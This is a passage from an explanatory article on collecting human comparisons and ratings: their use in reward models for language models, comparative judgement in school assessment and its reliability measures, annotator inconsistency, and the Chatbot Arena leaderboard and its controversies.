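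The annotators had also explained their preferences in writing, and Wang and colleagues trained models to write such explanations before naming a winner. These models passed 88.1% of tasks. Models trained to read both answers and name the winner without explanation passed 90.0%, still fewer than models that score each answer separately. The researchers suspect that judging two answers together is harder for a model. If so, a format that makes judging easier for people may not make it easier for models trained on their judgments.

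The scores from the model trained on ratings can also be interpreted on their own. They mostly lie between 0 and 4, like the annotators' ratings, so a developer can discard every training example that scores below 3. The final model, whose last stage of training used comparisons, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 that could be interpreted only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

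Since then, researchers have largely looked for better ways to use graded answers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes a framework for training reward models on ordered categories such as "slightly better" and "much better". *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of a broader family of probabilistic reward models. In 2025, Wang and colleagues followed their earlier dataset with HelpSteer3-Preference, which extends human comparisons to more kinds of tasks and more languages.

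Many projects that appear to train on comparisons use pairs built from ratings. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) took three datasets of rated answers and paired the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each prompt. Two of the datasets had about three or four answers per prompt, which allowed clear contrasts. The third, HelpSteer2, has only two, so the pairs were often close in rating, and the paper's gaze-based method helped least there. Wang and colleagues had tried the same conversion in early experiments and got comparatively poor reward models. They think annotators who rate answers have different expectations from those who compare them.

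### Who makes the comparisons now

Textbooks still present pairwise comparison as the standard method. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit into models of choice. Both reasons are mathematical. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that comparisons are often easier and more reliable than scores. It says the labels can come from ordinary annotators, experts, AI models or programs that check whether an answer is right. Training uses the same loss for all of these sources. Companies publish little about how much they use each one, so it is hard to say what share of the labels still comes from people.

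Cost is a reason to use AI judges instead of people. In 2017, five thousand comparisons of Atari clips took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. In 2020, comparing summaries took thousands of hours, and long reports or large programs take even longer to judge. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often based on AI judges, and weights the training examples to make better use of this mixed data. It still uses human preferences to test whether the weighting works.

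Developers can also use models to produce more training pairs from a limited amount of human work. The developers of Qwen2, a Chinese language model, had it write several answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as a pair for DPO. If the reward model was trained on people's comparisons, each of their choices influences many pairs that nobody looked at, and so does any habit such as favouring longer answers.

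AI judges don't reproduce human choices exactly. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other. The models' labels matched people's moderately well on which answer was better, but poorly on how much better. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with another whose training data included judgments by GPT-4. The two scored within 2.2 points of each other on test questions with human labels, but the second model scored 11 to 19 points higher on questions where GPT-4 had supplied the correct answers. Someone who used only AI labels for both training and testing would have thought the second model was much better.

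With rubrics, people write the standard and a model does the judging. The model can use a rubric to compare two answers, and Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work that produced preference data on harmlessness this way. It can also award points to one answer at a time, with the total used as the reward. This second method returns to absolute ratings, and it suits tasks where experts can list what a good answer must contain. But in *JudgmentBench*, rubric totals hardly differed between excellent and mediocre legal work, and if both earn the same reward, the model being trained can't learn to produce the better one.

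Software can check the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or a program that has a set of tests, so people don't need to compare answers. Automatic checks also avoid a mistake that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns about, where annotators reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. A developer can turn the results into comparisons by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one.

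Many chatbot requests have no such check. Among the customer prompts Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification tasks or questions with an answer to find. The mix has surely changed since 2022, as programming has become a major use of language models. But the quality of a story, a condolence letter or the tone of advice still depends on what people think of it, so an AI judge or a rubric has to be checked against human judgments of some kind.

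## Records from school marking, annotation projects and public model rankings

Schools, AI companies and a popular website have collected comparisons for years as part of their ordinary work. Their records cover far more people and items than most experiments do. But the organisations chose whether to ask for comparisons or ratings, how many answers to collect and whom to ask, so a high reliability figure may come from having many judges or clear-cut items rather than from asking for comparisons.

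### How judges' choices become marks

Education researchers call marking by comparison "comparative judgement". A judge picks the better of two pieces of student work, known as scripts. Many judges do this for many pairs, and software fits a Bradley–Terry model to their choices to give each script a score and a standard error. Alastair Pollitt, who directed research at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, argued that comparing cancels out the differences between strict and lenient judges.

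*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early large trial by Kimbell's team at Goldsmiths, University of London. Students at 17 schools produced 357 digital portfolios, each recording seven hours of design work. Twenty-eight judges, mostly teachers from those schools, made 3,416 comparisons. That is about 5% of the possible pairs, but each portfolio appeared in about 19 comparisons.

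Turning the scores into grades takes a further step, because comparisons don't show how good a script is in absolute terms. In the Goldsmiths trial, the team set grades through a separate process. Exam boards can also add scripts whose grades they already know and use those scripts' positions as grade boundaries. *What the latest ACJ research means for real‑world assessment* (2026), published by RM Compare, which sells comparative judgement software, recommends using such scripts along with panels that decide where each grade begins.

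The grades of scripts near a boundary remain uncertain even when overall reliability is high. The portfolio scores had a standard deviation of almost 3, and the typical uncertainty in a score was 0.67. If the scores were normally distributed, about 18% of portfolios would lie within 0.67 of a boundary in the middle of the scale and could easily belong on the other side of it.

### What the reliability figures mean

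The usual measure of reliability in this field is scale separation reliability, or SSR:

SSR = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores.

In the Goldsmiths trial, the spread of the scores was 4.45 times their uncertainty, so scale separation reliability (SSR) was 1 − 1/4.45², or 0.95. Researchers usually treat 0.70 as acceptable. But the scores and their uncertainty come from the same model, so SSR can be too high if the model's assumptions are wrong.

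A more direct check is to divide the judges at random into two groups, calculate scores from each group's choices and correlate the two sets of scores. This split-half correlation underestimates the reliability of the full project's scores, because each set uses only half the data. No More Marking's *Reliability*, guidance from another company that runs comparative judgement for schools, calls SSR "contentious and arguably opaque" and advises researchers to report agreement between groups of judges alongside it.

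Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, calculated scale separation reliability (SSR) and split-half correlation for 101 sets of comparisons, about three-quarters of them from education. The median SSR was 0.91 and the median split-half correlation was 0.79. Correcting 0.79 for the halved data with the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.88, so the two measures are usually fairly close. But in one unpublished study with nine novice judges, SSR was 0.76 while the split-half correlation was 0.26. Kinnear and colleagues recommend aiming for an SSR of at least 0.80 instead of 0.70.

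These figures may overstate the method's reliability. Of the 102 publications that qualified for the analysis, only 33 led to usable data, and researchers may be more willing to share favourable results. The collection also has no ratings of the same scripts, so it shows that comparative judgement can be reliable but not that it is more reliable than marking.

### How many comparisons a script needs

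Advice on this question is easy to misread because researchers count comparisons in two ways. A project with 100 scripts and 1,000 comparisons has ten comparisons per script, but each script appears in 20 because every comparison involves two scripts. In 2019, Verhavert and colleagues analysed 49 educational assessments and gave their advice in appearances, as did *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022), which used simulations. Kinnear and colleagues recommend "ten comparisons for every representation", which means 20 appearances each. The table converts all this advice to the same units.

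| Source and aim | Appearances per script | Comparisons for 100 scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Verhavert and colleagues, reliability of 0.70 | 10–14 | 500–700 |
| Kinnear and colleagues, generally sufficient | 20 | 1,000 |
| Verhavert and colleagues, reliability of 0.90 | 26–37 | 1,300–1,850 |
| *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, accurate SSR | 41 | 2,050 |

The records are a poor guide to how much one project would gain from more comparisons. Among the 64 sets that Kinnear and colleagues knew did not use adaptive pairing (choosing pairs based on earlier results), sets with twice as many appearances per script had an SSR only about 0.02 higher on average. Within one project, doubling the appearances should roughly halve the squared error, which would raise an SSR of 0.85 to about 0.92. Some projects already had so many comparisons that more could hardly help, and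 others may have collected more because their organisers expected the items to be hard to judge. In three studies where ordinary consumers compared coffee, ice cream or pizza, SSR stayed below 0.80 even though each product appeared more than 100 times, presumably because people's tastes differed.

The number of judges also complicates the usual claim that comparative judgement beats marking. In many exams, one person marks each script, whereas a comparative score may combine 20 judgements by many people. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* (2018) argues that the method's strength is producing judgements of each script quickly, and asks whether simpler mark schemes could make ordinary marking faster too. If one quick mark had a reliability of 0.65, the average of five would reach 0.90 by the Spearman–Brown formula, about the same as a typical comparative judgement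 project.

### How adaptive pairing can produce reliability from nothing

In the Goldsmiths trial, software chose the pairs. For the first four rounds, it matched portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. After that, it looked for portfolios whose scores were about 0.67 apart, so that the better one would win about two times in three. Pairs with a wider gap would have been easier to judge but less informative.

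Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that this kind of pairing can greatly inflate SSR. They obtained values above 0.80 even from random data, where the true reliability is zero.

For example, suppose that 16 essays are equally good and the judges choose between them by tossing coins. After four rounds of Swiss pairing, one essay will have won all four of its comparisons and another will have lost all four. The software scores the unbeaten essay highly and matches it with other essays that have been lucky. It wins about half of these comparisons, and because its opponents also have high scores, the software treats this as evidence that the essay is as good as they are. If its opponents had been chosen at random, winning half would have suggested that the essay was average, and its score would have fallen.

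The same happens in reverse to the unlucky essays, and few comparisons between the two groups reveal the mistake. The scores therefore spread much further than they should. An SSR above 0.80 means that the variance of the scores is more than five times the average squared error, even though the essays in this example have no real differences.

Results from real projects are consistent with this explanation. In projects with fewer than 52 appearances per script, Kinnear and colleagues found an average SSR of 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it. The adaptive projects may have differed in other ways, so this gap alone doesn't measure the inflation.

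A test with the International Baccalaureate, which runs exams in many countries, is more direct. Kimbell reports that two teams of judges used adaptive software to rank the same essays on the theory of knowledge. SSR was 0.95, so the two teams' scores should have correlated at about 0.95, but they correlated at only 0.64. The teams may also have valued different things in an essay, which SSR can miss too. In two mathematics studies that used the same software, SSR was about 0.90 and the two teams' scores correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, so SSR isn't always badly wrong.

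The software's developers accepted the criticism. In 2018, Rangel-Smith and Lynch simulated the judging of 100 items and recommended widening the gap between compared scripts from 0.67 to between 1.5 and 2.5. They also advised against trusting SSR until after at least 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5, or 12 with a gap of 2.5. The company behind RM Compare has since bought the software and adopted these changes.

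Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 with at least 15 rounds was a sensible solution, but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth using. The table gives a rough answer based on the Bradley–Terry model. It shows how much information one comparison supplies, as a percentage of the information from comparing two equal scripts. The figures for random pairs assume normally distributed scores.

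| How the software picks a pair | Better script wins | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 apart | 66% | 90% |
| 1.5 apart | 82% | 60% |
| 2.5 apart | 92% | 28% |
| At random, scores with a standard deviation of 1.9 | varies | about 50% |
| At random, scores with a standard deviation of 6.6 | varies | about 17% |

Bramley considers a standard deviation of 1.9 realistic. At that spread, pairing scripts 1.5 apart gives only about a fifth more information per comparison than random pairing, and pairing them 2.5 apart gives less than random pairing. Adaptive pairing helps much more when scripts vary very widely. Rangel-Smith and Lynch assumed a standard deviation of 6.6 for expert judges, and found that adaptive pairing could then reach the same true reliability ten rounds sooner. For most school essays, random pairing seems the better choice, because it is nearly as efficient and its reliability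 figure is easier to trust.

### Does a reliable ranking measure the right thing?

In *Beyond reliability*, Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026) tested adaptive comparative judgement on long exam answers by third-year law students in Norway. According to RM Compare, whose software they used, reliability was high even though almost all the examiners were new to the method. Most students received the same grade as under ordinary marking, or an adjacent one.

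That is a lenient standard, because two people assigning six grades completely at random would give identical or adjacent grades 44% of the time, and more often if most of the grades were middling. The study also raised the concern that examiners who make many quick decisions about long answers might favour fluent writing over sound legal reasoning, a bias that high reliability can't rule out.

In 2022, Kelly and colleagues criticised some supporters' argument that comparative judgement is inherently valid because it pools the views of experts. A reply by researchers at Loughborough University summarises their objections, including that studies define "expert" in different ways and that school students sometimes produce much the same ranking as experts. The similarity in rankings could support either side, because students may recognise good work, or both groups may be responding to something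 superficial, such as neatness or length. Correlating the two rankings can't distinguish these explanations, but testing whether they predict another measure of ability in the students who produced the work might.

### How well annotators agree when they compare AI answers

The makers of AI training data usually report how often two people chose the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues, who built InstructGPT, found 72.6% agreement among the annotators who supplied its training data and 77.3% among a separate group. In Stiennon and colleagues' earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported only about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers.

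Chance would produce 50% agreement. If every pair has a better answer, and each annotator independently picks it with the same probability, then 73% agreement means that each is right about 84% of the time, and 63% agreement means about 76%. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so annotators are probably almost always right on some and close to guessing on others. The figures also depend on which answers a company chose to pair, so they can't show which company had the more careful annotators.

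None of these percentages measures whether a person would give the same answer again, and most widely used datasets don't include the repeated items needed to check this.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined repeats that happened to occur in two datasets, both of which used 100-point scales. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and rated the answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI model to comply with various requests.

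One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In the exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help. In a set of 683 pairs of very similar items, where the same person rated both items in each pair, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs. The share is 55% in an appendix that uses a much larger pool of pairs, so the figure depends heavily on which items count as repeats.

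The PluriHarms test included pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 281 cases, a person rated both requests in a pair. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a score of 100 and a reworded version a score of 0. These results come from only three pairs, which one researcher judged to be equivalent.

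Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone had given identical PRISM items very different ratings. They attributed 25 to the person having no real opinion and 14 to the person forming one on the spot, as in the experiments on constructed preferences. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the counts don't show how common either problem is among all annotators' answers. A misplaced slider could also look much like a lack of opinion.

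They then tested whether inconsistent annotators affect the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful. Removing the less consistent annotators changed that verdict for 18.6% of requests. An appendix describes a simulation in which groups of five annotators voted on each request. Drawing the groups only from the more consistent half of the annotators changed 17 verdicts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed 11. If the 18.6% refers to those 17 changes, the test covered about 91 requests.

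The more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest, so removing the other half makes the dataset stricter.

It is less clear that the stricter people are better judges. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by how much a person's ratings varied among requests on the same theme, relative to that person's overall variation. Suppose one person gives four requests about animal cruelty scores of 95, 100, 90 and 100, while another gives them 30, 60, 80 and 95 because each request is more graphic than the last. The second person could count as less consistent, despite drawing sensible distinctions and never contradicting themselves. Some of the link between consistency and strictness may therefore come from how consistency was measured.

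All these results come from ratings, although the paper presents them as a challenge to AI training with human feedback, which mostly uses comparisons. They don't show whether people who compare answers are more or less consistent. Someone who rates an answer 87 one day and 54 the next may still prefer it to another answer both times. Ghafouri and colleagues note that comparing two actual answers can be a more direct task than giving an opinion on an abstract question. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

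### Giving more weight to reliable annotators

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) keep every annotator but trust some more than others. Their method first estimates which answer is better in each pair, then calculates how often each annotator agrees with those estimates. It uses the agreement rates to improve the estimates, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

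Suppose it finds that one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first prefers answer A, and the other two prefer answer B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the probability that A is better is

(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 80%.

The method therefore overrules the majority. The full version also estimates how often each person calls a tie and when they do so wrongly.

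The method then gives a pair more weight in training when reliable annotators agree on it. If the annotators are equally reliable, a three-to-two vote gets about 58% of the weight of a unanimous vote. Ordinary DPO training would weight both equally.

Huang and colleagues added the method to DPO and two related techniques. They trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 annotators, and on HelpSteer2, where they converted ratings into preferences. They measured how often the trained models' answers beat those of older versions of GPT-4, as judged by an AI model. The method raised 32 of the 36 win rates and lowered four, and 15 of the gains were too large for chance to explain easily.

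The win rate on difficult requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with DPO. The largest gains came with SimPO, a technique that had worked badly on HelpSteer2. The method raised one win rate there from 12.3% to 25.6%, still below the 31.6% the model had scored before any of this training.

Most of the improvement seems to come from cleaner labels. Without the extra weight for agreement, the win rate still rose from 43.7% to 45.4%. Estimating reliability also raised the share of MultiPref pairs labelled as ties from 12% to 29%, and the researchers left ties out of training. Simply removing the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence raised the win rate to 45.2%, so a project that records confidence could get about half of the benefit this way. But removing those pairs helped little or not at all on the other two measures.

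The method requires a record of which answers came from the same person. HelpSteer2 doesn't include one, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first-listed answers as one annotator's, all the second-listed ones as another's, and so on. If those positions mix different people, the estimates can't describe any individual. Like the rater model of Aczel and colleagues, the method will also make someone with a consistent minority taste look unreliable.

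### Public rankings of AI models

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a website that asks the public to compare AI models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley helped to launch it in 2023. A visitor types a question and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for one, calls a tie or says both are bad, and only then learns which models wrote the answers. Hiding the names prevents people from voting for a favourite company, unless they recognise a model's style or ask the model who made it.

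The site first used the Elo system from chess, then switched to fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together. Elo updates a player's score after every game and gives recent results more influence, which suits players whose skill changes. A fixed version of an AI model doesn't change between votes, so all its results should count equally. The published scores use a chess-like scale, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time and a 20-point lead about 53%.

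Random error is small when each model has thousands of votes. At the 26,000 comparisons per model that Sun and colleagues cite, the standard error would be two or three points. For *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) also had experts judge a sample of the same contests. The public's votes matched the experts' choices 72 to 83% of the time, and the experts matched one another 79 to 90% of the time. But visitors choose their own questions and vote only if they want to, so the ranking describes what these visitors prefer on the questions they ask.

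Visitors also like long answers with headings, lists and bold type. In August 2024, the site introduced a correction that adds these features to the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds that A beats B = difference in model scores + effect of the difference in style.

Suppose a model wins 60% of its contests against a rival, which corresponds to log odds of 0.41. If its longer answers add 0.25 to that figure, the remaining 0.16 corresponds to a win rate of 54%. Length mattered far more than the other features. After the correction, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell in the ranking, while several Claude models rose.

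The site randomizes which models answer a question, but not how long their answers are. As with the length test in JudgmentBench, longer answers may also be more complete, in which case the correction removes credit for some real quality as well as for padding. The correction also assumes that extra length has the same effect on every question, although a visitor who asks for the name of a capital city probably wants a shorter answer than one who asks for a business plan.

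Companies have good reason to tune their models to what voters like. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported an Arena score that put one of them in second place. That score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released entered the ranking in 32nd place. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

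Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that the site's practices favoured large companies. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best result benefits partly from luck. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 7 points, roughly what 3,000 votes would give, the highest score will be about 14 points too high on average. This small advantage, equivalent to winning 52% of contests instead of 50%, is enough to change the order of closely ranked models.

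Private testing also gives a company more chances to learn what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. They called for limiting private versions and publishing the results of every one.

LMArena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to every developer, and that the paper understated how often open models appeared. It also objected that the paper's simulation treated differences between versions as luck, when a company may be choosing its best model. New votes after a release also reduce the effect of a lucky start. These points answer much of the complaint about luck but not the one about access to data, because a model trained to match Arena voters' preferences will keep winning their votes. In May 2025,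 LMArena made its style-corrected ranking the default.
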